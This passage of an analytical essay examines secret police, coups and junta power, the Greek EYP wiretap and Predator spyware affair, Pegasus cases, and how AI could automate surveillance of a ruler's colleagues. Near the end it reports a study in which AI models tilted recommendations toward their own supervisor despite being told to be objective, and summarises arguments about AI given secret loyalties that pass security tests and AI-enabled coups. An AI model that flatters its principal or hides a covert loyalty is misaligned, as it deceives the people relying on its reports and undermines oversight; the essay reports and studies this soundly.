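Dictatorships with a secret police may also have fewer coups for other reasons. They tend to be richer, for example. To account for this, Choulis compared each country only with itself, in years with and without an agency. The coefficient was −0.668 and still statistically significant. Adding the military spending and income variables cut the sample to 420 country-years and shrank the coefficient to −0.182, with an uncertainty range wide enough to include both a large protective effect and a harmful one. He attributes this to the lost data, and the effect did return when he left out military spending and recovered most of the sample. His explanation is reasonable, but the most demanding test remains inconclusive.

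He also tested whether an agency that existed several years earlier was still associated with fewer coup attempts, and it was at almost every interval he tried. The coefficient was −0.81 for an agency two years earlier and −1.22 for one fifteen years earlier. He takes this as a sign that the protection is stable. But the ruler has often changed after fifteen years, so an association that lasts that long could just as well come from some lasting feature of the country, such as a disciplined army.

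Choulis's main measure counts each agency from the year after its founding, because informer networks take months to build. Any coup attempt in the founding year, when a leader is probably most vulnerable, therefore falls among the years without a secret police. If founding an agency provokes some coups that year, the estimates make the agency look safer than it is.

His own appendix gives a reason to worry about this. In years when a ruler created a new counterweight force, the odds of a coup attempt were about 3.6 times as high, although the number of existing forces made no difference. The new force is not necessarily the cause, because rulers may create one after hearing of a plot. Nobody has run the same test for the year a secret police force is created.

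Knowing whether a country has a secret police adds little to a forecast of coup attempts. Given one random year with a coup attempt and one without, a model with all the other variables assigns the higher risk to the coup year about 76% of the time. Adding the secret police raises this to about 77%. An agency can still greatly affect a ruler's odds while being a minor factor in coups overall.

### Senior and junior officers

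Members of a junta are usually senior officers, so the most relevant result in the thesis is one that Choulis put in the appendix. He separated coups by senior officers from coups by junior ones, using data that cover only the Middle East and North Africa. Where a secret police existed, junior officers attempted clearly fewer coups. The coefficient for them was −0.73 in the simple model and −0.80 with controls. For senior officers it was −0.22 and −0.03, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. (These come from a different kind of model, so they do not convert to odds in the same way.)

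He warns against generalizing from one region and as few as 537 country-years. The warning applies especially to the last figure, because its 95% range, from about −1.0 to 0.9, includes the estimate for junior officers. The data provide no evidence that a secret police works against generals, but they do not show that it fails.

The difference might be real, because a general needs fewer partners than a captain to stage a coup and has ordinary reasons to talk to other generals. Babangida in Nigeria and Ioannidis in Greece were senior officers who overthrew rulers with active security agencies. If the regional pattern holds elsewhere, a secret police protects a junta's leader mainly from lower-ranking soldiers, and much less from the other junta members.

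### What the list of agencies leaves out

The thesis's list includes a single Chilean entry for the DINA and the CNI (1973–1990), Amin's State Research Bureau in Uganda (1971–1979), and an Ethiopian agency listed as the "Public Security-Central Investigation Unit" (1975–1991).

The statistics treat every year in an entry the same. Ethiopia counts as having a secret police both in 1976, when Mengistu lost an open contest with his colleagues, and in 1978, when nobody in the Derg could challenge him. The data don't record who controlled the agency, which is what matters most inside a junta.

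The coding rules define secret police by whom they answer to. The thesis counts an agency if it answers directly to the "regime leadership". *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl 2024), which supplied a revised version of the data, counts an agency if it answers directly to "the autocratic leader". Neither version records which of several rulers received the agency's reports. The thesis's list includes Argentina's Battalion 601, an army unit, alongside agencies that worked for a single ruler.

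Choulis relied mostly on books and articles in English and acknowledges that this may bias his list toward Europe and the Americas, but he argues that the fairly even spread of cases across regions limits the problem. The list omits Obote's General Service Unit, which Amin dissolved, because Uganda's entry begins in 1971. It also gives the wrong name for Taiwan's agency, "Sigurimi", which was Albania's.

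A list of secret police agencies drawn from published histories will tend to include the long-lived ones and miss some of the failures. Historians are more likely to study an agency that served a ruler for thirty years than one whose ruler fell after eighteen months, which may have left only a paragraph in a newspaper. These omissions would make secret police look better at preventing coups than they are.

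### Who founds a secret police

If secret police reduce coup attempts, rulers might create them after surviving an attempt. Mehrl and colleagues looked for the conditions that precede their founding. They counted 31 foundings in 29 countries between 1951 and 2018, including two each in Iran and Cuba.

They had 44 possible explanations to test, more than the number of events, so an ordinary regression would find patterns in noise. They used LASSO, a method that penalizes a model for every explanation it uses. A variable stays in only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, and the coefficients of the rest are set to zero. To choose the size of the penalty, they divided the data into three parts with about equal numbers of foundings, fitted the model on two parts and checked its predictions on the third. They repeated the selection with a simpler step-by-step method and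 a slightly different equation, which made four versions in all.

Personalization remained associated with the founding of a secret police in all four versions. The index of personalization runs from 0 to 1 and is taken from the year before the founding. In the main version, the odds of founding a secret police were about five times as high for a ruler at the top of the index as for one at the bottom. Few rulers are at either extreme. If two rulers' scores differed by a typical amount (0.27), the odds would be about 1.5 times as high for the one with the higher score.

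This evidence is weaker than the fourfold agreement suggests. The 95% range for the main estimate only just excludes zero, and researchers who pick the strongest variables and then measure them in the same data tend to get estimates that are too large. When Mehrl and colleagues added year-to-year changes in the variables to the list of candidates, personalization was no longer selected, but a rise in clientelism, the exchange of favors for support, was. They suggest this may be connected with a ruler's efforts to gain personal control, which is possible but would need its own test.

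Protests, organized opposition movements, rival states and successful coups in neighboring countries predicted the founding of a secret police agency. A past coup attempt did not predict one in any version of the analysis. Mehrl and colleagues conclude that rulers create these agencies to prevent threats from growing, mainly threats from outside the regime.

That is compatible with the fall in coup attempts that Choulis found, because a ruler can set up an agency to use against the opposition and later use it on his colleagues. In the main model, the odds of founding a secret police fell by about 4% with each year the regime had lasted, so the typical founder is early in his rule, when officers are also most likely to still share power.

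Yet the study probably leaves out the most relevant cases, the juntas that overthrew an elected government and set up a secret police within weeks. These are the clearest examples of officers founding a secret police while they were still near equals. Mehrl and colleagues disregard a founding if the country was not a dictatorship in the previous year, since they would have no earlier values to predict it from. Chile was a democracy in 1972, so the rule should exclude the DINA, and it should exclude Argentina in 1976 for the same reason.

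### What the index of personal rule contains

The index that Mehrl and colleagues used comes from Geddes, Wright and Frantz, who answered a set of factual questions about each dictatorship for each year. Joseph Wright developed the scoring further, and his *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* used dozens of such features to separate personal rule from party dominance and military rule. The scoring method estimates a ruler's overall score from which questions get a yes.

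Four of the eight questions concern the security forces: whether the ruler personally controls the security apparatus, has created a paramilitary force loyal to himself, promotes officers for loyalty, and purges officers without trial. The other four concern civilian rule: whether he controls appointments to high office, whether he created a support party, whether he chooses its executive committee, and whether that committee only rubber-stamps his decisions.

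Control of the security apparatus is therefore part of the definition of personal rule. Anyone who used the full index to test whether a private secret police makes a junta leader dominant would automatically find some support for it, because a leader who took over the agency would gain a yes on one of the eight questions even if his colleagues could still overrule him on everything else.

The overlap also affects the study of foundings, in the opposite direction. A ruler who already controls the old police scores high on personalization and may then replace it with his own agency, as Amin replaced Obote's unit. In such cases, the result that personalized rulers create secret police shows only that rulers who already run the security services reorganize them.

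A researcher could drop the question about control and recalculate the scores. Chin, Song and Wright (2022), in *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships*, went part of the way by building a separate index for the security forces, although control of the apparatus is one of its five items. Their main subject is protest, but they also suggest that personal control might prevent coups because everyone can see that some units are loyal to the ruler. This differs from the theory of an information monopoly, in which plotters are deterred by what they do not know.

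The question about control and the list of secret police also identify different rulers. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* has answers for 20,904 months of rule, and in 65% of them the ruler personally controlled the security apparatus. Choulis found a secret police in 34% of country-years, but the samples differ, so the gap is only approximate. Many rulers evidently control the security forces without a separate secret police, and some secret police serve a ruling group.

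### After a failed coup

Personal rule tends to grow in jumps. Timoneda and colleagues studied 139 failed coups in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. A ruler's score on the index rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 after he survived one. Most of the increase after a failed coup came within two years.

Researchers tested whether these rulers' scores were already rising before the coup attempts. They matched 23 rulers who had survived an attempt with a weighted mix of similar rulers who had not, and after twelve months the survivors were again about 0.06 ahead. Scores did not rise in the years before a failed coup, and they fell in the short term after a failed assassination. A failed coup forces officers to choose sides in public, but an assassin often acts almost alone, so the ruler learns little from a failed assassination about who else is against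 him.

The appendix breaks the jump down by question. For each question, it gives the average change in the answer after a failed coup, calculated separately for each of the two lists of coups.

| Question | Change after a failed coup | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes officers for loyalty (scored 0 to 2) | 0.16 and 0.24 | Yes |
| Purges officers without trial | 0.08 and 0.16 | Yes |
| Controls appointments to high office | 0.12 and 0.10 | Yes |
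| Personally controls the security apparatus | 0.10 and 0.09 | No |
| Created a support party | 0.07 and 0.07 | Borderline |
| Created a loyal paramilitary force | 0.04 and 0.07 | Borderline on one list |
| Committee only rubber-stamps | 0.06 and 0.02 | No |
| Chooses the party committee | 0.00 and −0.03 | No |

Rulers who survive a coup mostly replace the people around them. The estimated increase in their control of the security apparatus is about as large as the estimate for high office, but it is too uncertain to rely on. Many of these rulers already controlled the apparatus before the coup, which left less room for an increase.

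Houari Boumédiène of Algeria did tighten his hold on a secret service. He governed from 1965 with a Council of the Revolution, 22 of whose 26 members were army officers. Colonel Tahar Zbiri, whose faction was strong on the council, attempted a coup in December 1967 and failed. Boumédiène then dissolved the general staff, took personal command of the armed forces and strengthened his grip on the secret service, the Sécurité Militaire. By 1970 the council had 14 members. His score rose from 0.43 to 0.59. But Algeria appears on the thesis's list only from 1990, so the coup statistics treat his years in power as years without a secret police.

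### Which came first

On 30 June 1973, Colonel Nadhim Kazzar led a failed plot from inside Iraq's public security department against President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr and his deputy, Saddam Hussein. Later that year the government created a new Department of General Intelligence, with Saddam's half-brother as its deputy head. By 1974 the regime's score had risen from 0.52 to 0.78. Choulis also dates Iraq's secret police to 1973.

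Yearly data cannot show the order of a coup attempt, a new agency and a jump in personal power if all three happen in the same year. This could also hide a real pattern. Mehrl and colleagues predict each founding from the previous year's conditions, so a coup attempt in June does not count as coming before an agency founded that November.

Official founding dates can also mislead. The DINA was operating seven months before the decree that officially created it. A dataset that dates agencies by decree may therefore make a ruler look dominant before he had a secret police, when he had already been using one for months.

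Choulis tried to estimate both the effect of secret police on coup attempts and the effect of coup attempts on secret police. In that model, having a secret police lowered the yearly risk of a coup attempt by 4.6 percentage points, close to his main result. But the model does not settle the matter, because it also implies that a coup attempt lowers the chance of having a secret police by 84 percentage points, which is hard to believe. He explains that new governments abolish the old agency, but that can happen only after a successful coup, and about half of coup attempts fail.

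The statistics slightly favor the view that rulers gather power before they found a secret police. Rulers who had already gathered power were somewhat more likely to found one, and rulers who survived failed coups gathered power quickly, mainly through promotions, appointments and purges. The difference is slight because nobody has properly tested whether a ruler's power over his colleagues also grows after he gains an agency of his own, which may well be true.

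Testing this would require month-by-month records of who could dismiss the head of each agency, who received its reports and in what form, and whether the other rulers kept their own intelligence services. It would also require a separate record of what the leader's colleagues lost, such as a command, a seat or a veto, that excludes control of the agency. The most useful cases would be changes of control that had little to do with rivalry inside the junta. The dissolution of the DINA comes close, since the trouble that led to it began with a bombing in Washington, but the CNI replaced the DINA at once.

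Even with such records, there may be too few juntas for a statistical answer. Suppose that 40% of junta leaders without their own secret police push out a founding colleague within five years, and that 60% of those with one do. A study would need about 95 juntas of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but only 55 autocracies of any type in the thesis ever had a secret police. Studying a few juntas with surviving paperwork is more likely to give a better answer. For example, a historian could use the transcripts of the Chilean junta's sessions to check whether the other commanders argued less once one man controlled the agency.

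## Digital surveillance already used against ministers, officials and officers

When a government spies on its own members through their phones, it leaves a different kind of record from the DINA or the State Research Bureau. Calls pass through a telephone company and spyware leaves traces on a phone, and people outside the government can sometimes examine both. Greece has the fullest record so far. After the prime minister took charge of the intelligence service, the service listened to one of his ministers and the chief of the armed forces. Greece is a democracy, and its prime minister depends on a party that can vote him out, whereas a junta's leader depends on officers with troops.

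### Greece: the service moves to the prime minister's office

Kyriakos Mitsotakis, of the conservative New Democracy party, took office in July 2019 and put the National Intelligence Service (EYP) under his direct control, as DW reported. Grigoris Dimitriadis, his nephew and chief of staff, oversaw it for him. EYP is not a secret police in the strict sense, because it does not use violence. It can obtain a person's calls and text messages through the telephone company on national security grounds if a prosecutor signs an order.

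The affair began with Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist. In August 2020 he asked the Authority for Communication Security and Privacy (ADAE), an independent regulator, whether anyone was monitoring his phone. According to To Vima, EYP stopped its surveillance of him the same day. In March 2021 parliament barred ADAE from telling people about wiretaps ordered for national security.

A year later Koukakis discovered that someone had also infected his phone with Predator, a commercial spyware program that can collect messages and photos and switch on the microphone and camera. That summer the European Parliament checked the phone of Nikos Androulakis, a member who also led the Greek opposition party PASOK, and found that someone had tried to infect it too.

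EYP had tapped Androulakis as well. Mitsotakis called that wiretap legal but "politically unacceptable" and said he had not known about it. EYP's chief and Dimitriadis lost their posts in August 2022. DW says Mitsotakis sacked them, while Euronews (2022) says they resigned.

### Six names, six confirmations

The newspaper *Documento* made the first claims of spying on people inside the government. In November 2022 it published 33 names, including the foreign, finance and development ministers, and alleged that EYP had spied on them on Dimitriadis's direct orders. Millet News lists several of them and adds that *Documento* later named the chief of the armed forces, General Konstantinos Floros.

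*Documento* also published what it said were EYP agents' summaries of calls and texts by Kostis Hatzidakis, the energy minister until a reshuffle on 4 January 2021. One of them, according to Greek Reporter (2022), described a businessman asking him to help with a solar power project. Another, dated the day of the reshuffle, summarized his reaction to being moved. If it is genuine, it contained information that a leader would want about a colleague he had just moved.

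The regulator, ADAE, then provided much better evidence. Alexis Tsipras, the main opposition leader, asked it whether EYP had tapped six people. European Business Review's *Chief prosecutor puts Greece's rule of law to the test* (2023) reports that on 10 January 2023 the country's chief prosecutor ruled that ADAE could not audit telephone companies to find out whom the secret services were watching. Two weeks later ADAE's head, Christos Rammos, confirmed to Tsipras that EYP had tapped all six.

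Tsipras read out six names in parliament. Keep Talking Greece (2023) lists Hatzidakis, Floros, a former national security adviser, and the former and current heads of defense procurement. The sixth was former army chief Charalambos Lalousis. Tsipras said that Hatzidakis was under surveillance from November 2020 to May 2021, according to The Irish Times' *Greek government to face no confidence vote over wiretapping scandal* (2023). He also said that EYP began tapping Floros and other officers in July 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Greek Ex-Prime Minister Requests Censure Motion Over Spy Scandal* (2023).

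ADAE's confirmation is stronger than most of the evidence on Chile or Uganda because it did not depend on a leak or a frightened witness. But it establishes only that the wiretaps existed, not why EYP wanted them or who read the results.

The government survived the no-confidence vote that Tsipras called, and New Democracy won the June 2023 elections. Hatzidakis said the news was "not nice" but did not blame the prime minister. In ot.gr's *Greek Labor Min. on wiretapping* (2023), he blames "Inspectors Clouseau" inside the service. Hatzidakis is now deputy prime minister. Floros stayed in command until January 2024.

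Their later careers are evidence against the idea that Mitsotakis used the wiretaps to break rivals, but they do not show whether a minister speaks as freely in cabinet after learning that the service recorded him for months. While a wiretap is secret, it cannot frighten anyone as the DINA's reputation did, so EYP's targets presumably went on talking.

### The Predator trial

On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people connected with companies that marketed Predator spyware. According to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), the court found that the operators had targeted people, including politicians, military personnel, journalists and business leaders, in 87 substantiated cases, some of which were only attempts. The court sentenced each defendant to 126 years and eight months, of which eight years are enforceable under Greek law, and suspended the sentences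 pending an appeal. It also sent prosecutors the names of nine other people, whom Dnews' *Athens Court Hands First Convictions in Greece's Predator Spyware Scandal* lists.

That makes thirteen people for at least 87 targets. Others must have read the messages, though how many is not known outside the operation. The DINA, by comparison, employed thousands. Ordinary wiretapping still takes labor. If *Documento*'s summaries are real, agents had to listen to Hatzidakis and write the summaries.

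The most difficult evidence for the government is the overlap between the two kinds of surveillance. Castel and Kumpula-Natri's 2026 draft report for the Council of Europe's assembly, *Honouring of membership obligations to the Council of Europe by Greece*, relays the trial prosecutor's observation that EYP was also watching a third of Predator's victims. That is 29 of the 87. Even if EYP had been tapping one in twenty prominent Greeks, chance alone would put only about four of the 87 on both lists.

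Two spies working independently might both target the same general, but they are less likely to both target Manolis Grafakos, a senior official responsible for waste management. EYP listened to him from March 2020, paused in June, and resumed on 24 November. In January 2021 he received his first text message carrying Predator, according to To Vima's *These are the common targets of Greek National Security Agency NSA Predator*.

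The trial produced other links to EYP. HIAS Greece's *The State of the Rule of Law in Greece* (2026), a report by eight civil-society groups, describes evidence that a vehicle belonging to Intellexa, the main company involved, had been inside EYP's restricted premises. It also reports that the prepaid card used to pay for text messages to the targets belonged to a man who got it from an acquaintance, who had admitted helping EYP. One of the eight groups, Reporters United, helped expose the affair, so the report is not neutral, but these details come from the court's ruling.

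The Greek government has consistently denied buying or using Predator, according to Dnews' *Greece convicts spyware figures in 'Predatorgate' scandal*. Intellexa's founder says the company serves only governments and law enforcement. Both statements could be true if the customer was another state, and the court asked prosecutors to consider espionage.

A serving EYP officer, Giannis Papadopoulos, has complained that someone infected his phone while he was handling classified information. A foreign operator would have an obvious interest in him, but so might a Greek one who wanted to monitor people inside the service.

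### Who gave the orders

The evidence does not show whether Mitsotakis received the intelligence on his ministers. If he did, he had a weaker version of the advantage that Pinochet got from his morning briefings. If he did not, Greece had an agency problem, because a service that answered to him was listening to his ministers without telling him. To Vima's list of eleven people whom EYP tapped and someone also targeted with Predator includes Giorgos Mylonakis, a top aide to Mitsotakis. A prime minister could want to check on an aide, but a rival within his office or a foreign state could want the same information.

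The records may never show who asked for the wiretaps. In May 2026 EYP's current head told a parliamentary committee that requests for surveillance are often made orally, and that the Androulakis file contains the order but not the reasons for it. Konstantinos Tzavellas, the prosecutor who signed the orders for the eleven, told parliament in 2022 that he knew the grounds for every order he signed, but declined to answer questions about the affair. He later became Greece's top prosecutor, and in April 2026 he declined to reopen the investigation.

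Officials who learn of a wiretap can also warn the colleague it targets. Castel and Kumpula-Natri report the case of Christos Boukoros, a deputy minister who resigned in June 2025 over an investigation into farm subsidy fraud. He testified that government sources close to the prime minister's office had told him a year earlier that his telephone was under surveillance. If his account is right, someone in government had learned of a wiretap in an investigation that reached the government.

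### What courts, regulators and reporters could reach

| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Supreme Court prosecutor | Found no evidence that the government had ordered the use of Predator |
| February 2026 | Athens misdemeanor court | Convicted four private individuals |
| April 2026 | Supreme Court prosecutor (Tzavellas) | Refused to reopen the case |
| 18 May 2026 | Council of State, the highest administrative court | Gave EYP three months to hand over Koukakis's file, or reconstruct it if destroyed |
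| 22 May 2026 | Parliament | The ruling party voted down an inquiry into links between EYP and Predator |
| Autumn 2026 | Supreme Court prosecutor (Evangelos Bakelas) | Dismissed Papadopoulos's complaint for lack of new evidence |

The appeal is due to open on 11 December 2026, according to Dnews' *Greek Supreme Court Decision Complicates Predator Defendants' Position Ahead of Appeal*. Koukakis has taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026), and a case by Androulakis is also pending there.

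The 2024 finding was based on a limited investigation. Castel and Kumpula-Natri note that investigators questioned only two confirmed victims and did not ask for access to Intellexa's bank accounts. The government still relies on the finding. In The Press Project's *Justice minister denies state agency involvement in wiretapping scandal*, the minister cites the prosecutor's conclusion that state services were not involved.

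No official has been convicted, and the public does not know who ordered the wiretaps, but outsiders learned more about them in four years than Chileans learned about the DINA's reporting line in thirty. Reporters published the names, an opposition leader could demand an answer from a regulator, and a court could trace text messages and the card that paid for them. In 1973, when Brigadier Ioannidis ran the military police, a Greek general who suspected a wiretap had no institution he could ask about it.

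People inside the ruling camp could use those institutions too. Antonis Samaras, a former New Democracy prime minister and Predator target, asked the Supreme Court for a full investigation in July 2026, according to Keep Talking Greece's *Former ND PM Samaras seeks full probe into Predator spyware surveillance* (2026). The party had expelled him in 2024, so he had less to lose than a serving minister.

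### Pegasus: infected phones and listed numbers

Pegasus, sold by the Israeli company NSO Group, collects much the same information as Predator. In July 2021 journalists and researchers published findings based on a leaked list of about 50,000 telephone numbers. The European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023) describes them as numbers that "may have been targeted". A number's presence on the list suggests that a customer was interested in its user. Only an examination of the phone can show that it was infected, and even that rarely identifies the customer.

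The best-supported case of spying on a government insider comes from Mexico. Alejandro Encinas, the under-secretary for human rights and an old ally of President Andrés Manuel López Obrador, was investigating the army's part in the disappearance of 43 students. In May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that his phone had been repeatedly infected with Pegasus spyware, and that a forensic analysis had confirmed this. Its sources said that the army was the only Mexican body with access to Pegasus at the time. López Obrador denied that his government spied on people and said he had told Encinas not to attach importance to the matter. Encinas left the government that October.

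The infection is therefore well established, but the claim that the army was responsible rests on the newspaper's sources. This case is closer to a junta than the Greek case, because the suspected watcher was an armed service and the target, a colleague of the president, was investigating it. The president either could not restrain the army or did not want to.

In Poland, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had hacked Ewa Wrzosek's phone six times in the summer of 2021. Wrzosek was a serving prosecutor who had criticized the government. In 2024, after a change of government, the new justice minister reported that Polish services had used the Pegasus spyware on 578 people between 2017 and 2022, a total that might otherwise have stayed secret. Most documented victims in Europe were not government insiders. The European Parliament's *Spyware*, which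 presents the conclusions of its 2023 inquiry, describes abuses meant to intimidate the opposition and silence critical media.

Reporters found the phone numbers of Morocco's king, Mohammed VI, and his prime minister on the leaked list, apparently selected by a Moroccan security service. Morocco denied using Pegasus. If a Moroccan service did select them, it had marked the king it was supposed to protect as a target, but nobody has published an examination of his phone.

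In India the list included two ministers, one of whom, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had just defended the government in parliament over the affair. A committee appointed by the Supreme Court later found malware on five of the 29 phones it examined, but could not establish that the malware was Pegasus. It also said the government had not cooperated.

In 2022 Spain's government announced that Pegasus spyware had infected the phones of the prime minister and the defense minister. The infections were proven, but suspicion fell on a foreign state, so ministers with infected phones were not necessarily spied on by their own government.

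### China: a system that local officials switched off

China's Communist Party watches its officials openly. Its Central Commission for Discipline Inspection can investigate any party member, and the commission's local branches have used data analysis to decide whom to investigate. In February 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on one such system, Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with party bodies. It compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged officials whose records showed unusual property transfers, land deals or construction spending.

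The newspaper reported that the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The party's discipline bodies punished 621,000 people in 2018 alone, so conventional methods still accounted for nearly all the cases.

Only about 30 counties and cities had tried Zero Trust, and some of them, including Mayang County in Hunan, had already dropped it. A researcher on the project said that officials there might not feel comfortable with the technology. The system was also poor at explaining why it had flagged someone, which gave its opponents a respectable reason to object. The local leaders who decided whether to keep it were among the people it could expose, and unlike the Greek ministers who were wiretapped without their knowledge, they knew about the system and could resist it.

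They had that choice only because the system was a local experiment. An order from the center would be much harder to refuse, and the center has removed far more powerful men. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. The official announcement accused them of serious corruption but did not explain how investigators built their cases, so it is unclear whether data analysis played any part.

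### AI and the messages of civil servants

In April 2025 Reuters reported, citing sources, that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that it was using AI to monitor staff communications, including for hostility to President Donald Trump or Musk. The environmental agency said it was considering AI to improve its administration and was not using it to make personnel decisions with Musk's team, but it did not directly address whether anyone was monitoring staff.

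Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not confirm that the monitoring had taken place. The reported targets were civil servants, who could not remove a president. Unlike Zero Trust, which searched land and property records for signs of theft, the software would read messages, which can show what an official thinks of the man in charge.

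## What AI surveillance would change for rulers who share power

Software that searches messages for signs of disloyalty would matter more in a junta than in an American agency, because a junta leader's colleagues can remove him. Nobody has documented a junta leader using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write, against the officers he governs with. A secret police collects information, reads it, links people to one another, judges their loyalty, reports to the ruler and acts, and AI helps far more with some of these steps than with others.

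### From the microphone to the arrest

The DINA had to put an informer or a wire near the people it wanted to hear. Senior officers now carry phones that hold years of their messages, and a ruler can reach those through the telephone company or with spyware. Breaking into a phone used to take rare experts or an expensive contract. An April column in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), an archive of columns by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-authors, describes a model from the American company Anthropic that could find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Anthropic therefore kept it from the general public. A May column reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a model already on sale from OpenAI, a competitor, to be comparable. Someone still has to plant a microphone in a room where nobody brings a phone.

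The worst bottleneck for secret police was reading what they collected. In *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, Bencherif (2026) repeats the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that the KGB never had enough people to read millions of reports on millions of citizens every day. Bencherif writes that AI turns dormant files into an archive that users can query. That would change the timing of a power struggle, because a leader is probably most exposed before his agency has built its informer networks. Software could search his colleagues' old messages in the first week, including those they wrote before they had any reason to be careful. Somebody should still listen to the original recording before the leader accuses a general, since a transcript that drops the word "not" reverses the meaning.

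Secret police once relied on card indexes and clerks' memories to find links between people. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that AI tools can now merge records on officials that used to sit in separate systems, so that leaders can find and punish those they consider disloyal on a large scale. A program could detect that the phones of two colonels from different regions were in the same village on three Sundays. It could not tell whether the colonels were plotting, so an agent might have to go and ask.

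Loyalty is hard to judge. Human informers have interests of their own, as James Bwogi's colleagues did when they wrote the letters that helped get him killed in Uganda. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky, in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), points out that an AI system can flag a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on such people. But a malicious letter can go into the software's data as easily as into a file. There are also very few coup plots in a single army, so there is little data to train a program on and almost no way to check its guesses. Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), think that AI can confirm who a known suspect is but does much worse at picking out dangerous people among millions. A junta leader's problem falls between these two tasks, because he knows which few men could overthrow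 him but wants to know what they intend.

Colonel Contreras decided what went into the DINA's bulletin and Pinochet's morning briefing. A ruler with a language model could ask it what the junta's admiral had said about him that week, and ask for the exact words, instead of depending on a director's selection.

An AI system that reports to one junta leader might favor him. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight AI models whether an invented company should cut an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached a target, and in half the trials income was just short of it. Some models were told they reported to the chief executive, and others that they reported to the board or to an outside auditor. All were told to be objective. When income was just short of the target, the recommended cuts grew by 8.1 percentage points if the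 models reported to the chief executive and by 4.3 points if they reported to the auditor.

That gap could be partly chance, but a follow-up test is more convincing. The recommended cuts grew by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor, against 4.2 when it went to another executive. Three of the eight models showed no clear tilt, and most of the eight were older or smaller than the best models then on sale. An executive's bonus is also a much smaller stake than a purge. Still, the advice shifted when little more than the reporting line changed. A leader who already suspects his air force chief could easily receive a well-argued summary that agrees with him.

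Moving against a fellow junta member still takes people, but AI can help create the pretext. Mengistu supposedly turned the Derg against General Aman Andom by playing a tape of a telephone call. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, saying that some of its anchors do not exist, and the AI methods used to create them can also fake a telephone call. Such forgeries may soon stop working, because once officers know how easy it is to fake a voice, they will trust recordings less, including genuine ones.

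### The argument about loyal machines

The size of a human secret police gave the other rulers some protection. Thousands of people knew part of what the DINA did, and some of them had come from the navy and the air force. Its director could also have turned on Pinochet. The risk that an agency will betray its ruler limits his power over his colleagues.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the broader case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report that the research group Forethought published in 2025. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally, or keep it, has always needed many other people, and those people can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe how sufficiently advanced AI could end that dependence:

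- A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him alone.
- The people who build a system could give it a secret loyalty, which would pass security tests and show itself only after the system was in use.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else has, for example in hacking, persuasion or planning.

They are mostly concerned with future systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and they include established democracies among the countries at risk. Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on how AI companies use their own systems internally, says that traditional coups need many conspirators, but that a small group could carry one out with highly advanced AI. According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), security forces restrain a government because they can refuse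 particular orders, and because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automation would weaken both restraints. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the end point, a dictator whose totally loyal drones and robots put down uprisings.

Exclusive access is the condition in this argument that a junta could meet soonest, because reading other people's messages is much easier to automate than occupying a capital. A leader might therefore have a near-monopoly on information for some years while his colleagues still had troops. Whether that made him safe would depend on the army's support. A leader who had it would be in Pinochet's position, but better informed. Khin Nyunt lacked it, and his files did not keep him in power.

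AI might also let a leader set up a secret police without the other rulers' permission. Contreras needed the other commanders' approval and their men to set up the DINA, and Leigh could later take his men back. A leader who buys software needs money, servers and a connection to the telephone network, and if his own branch of the military runs that network, the other commanders might never hear of the surveillance. Founding a secret police used to be one of the more visible steps toward personal rule, but AI could make it much harder to notice.

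### The price of listening to 200 officers

Suppose a leader wants to hear everything his 200 most senior officers say near a phone and read everything they write. The table sets out one week of this work. The quantities and prices are assumptions, though the prices are ordinary. The transcription price, $0.36 an hour, is what OpenAI charged when it opened its Whisper transcription service to other companies in 2023. AI companies charge for reading and writing by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long.

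| Item | Assumption | One week |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | 30 hours per officer, at 150 words a minute | 6,000 hours, or 54 million words |
| Messages | 700 per officer, 40 words each | 5.6 million words |
| Human listeners | Two hours of work for each hour of talk | 300 people |
| Human readers | 200 words a minute | 12 people |
| Machine transcription | $0.36 per hour of talk | $2,160 |
| Machine reading | $5 per million tokens, 80 million tokens | $400 |
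| Machine-written summaries | $25 per million tokens, 4 million tokens | $100 |

The software would cost about $2,700 a week, or $140,000 a year. The 312 people would cost $3.1 million a year if each earned $10,000. Even if the software's prices were ten times higher, it would cost less than half as much as the people. The cost would probably be above $140,000, because a careful leader would not send his generals' conversations to a foreign company, and running a model on his own servers takes hardware and skilled staff. He would also need working phones and microphones, and transcription that could handle dialect, bad lines and several men talking at once.

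But any government can afford 312 clerks, and the DINA employed far more. The bigger benefit of AI is that fewer people would know about the spying. If each of the 312 clerks had a 1% chance of telling somebody within a year, the chance that nobody talked would be about 4%. With ten engineers and analysts instead, it would be 90%. A leader who spies on officers with troops needs few people to know, just as a coup plotter does.

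### Rare plots and false alarms

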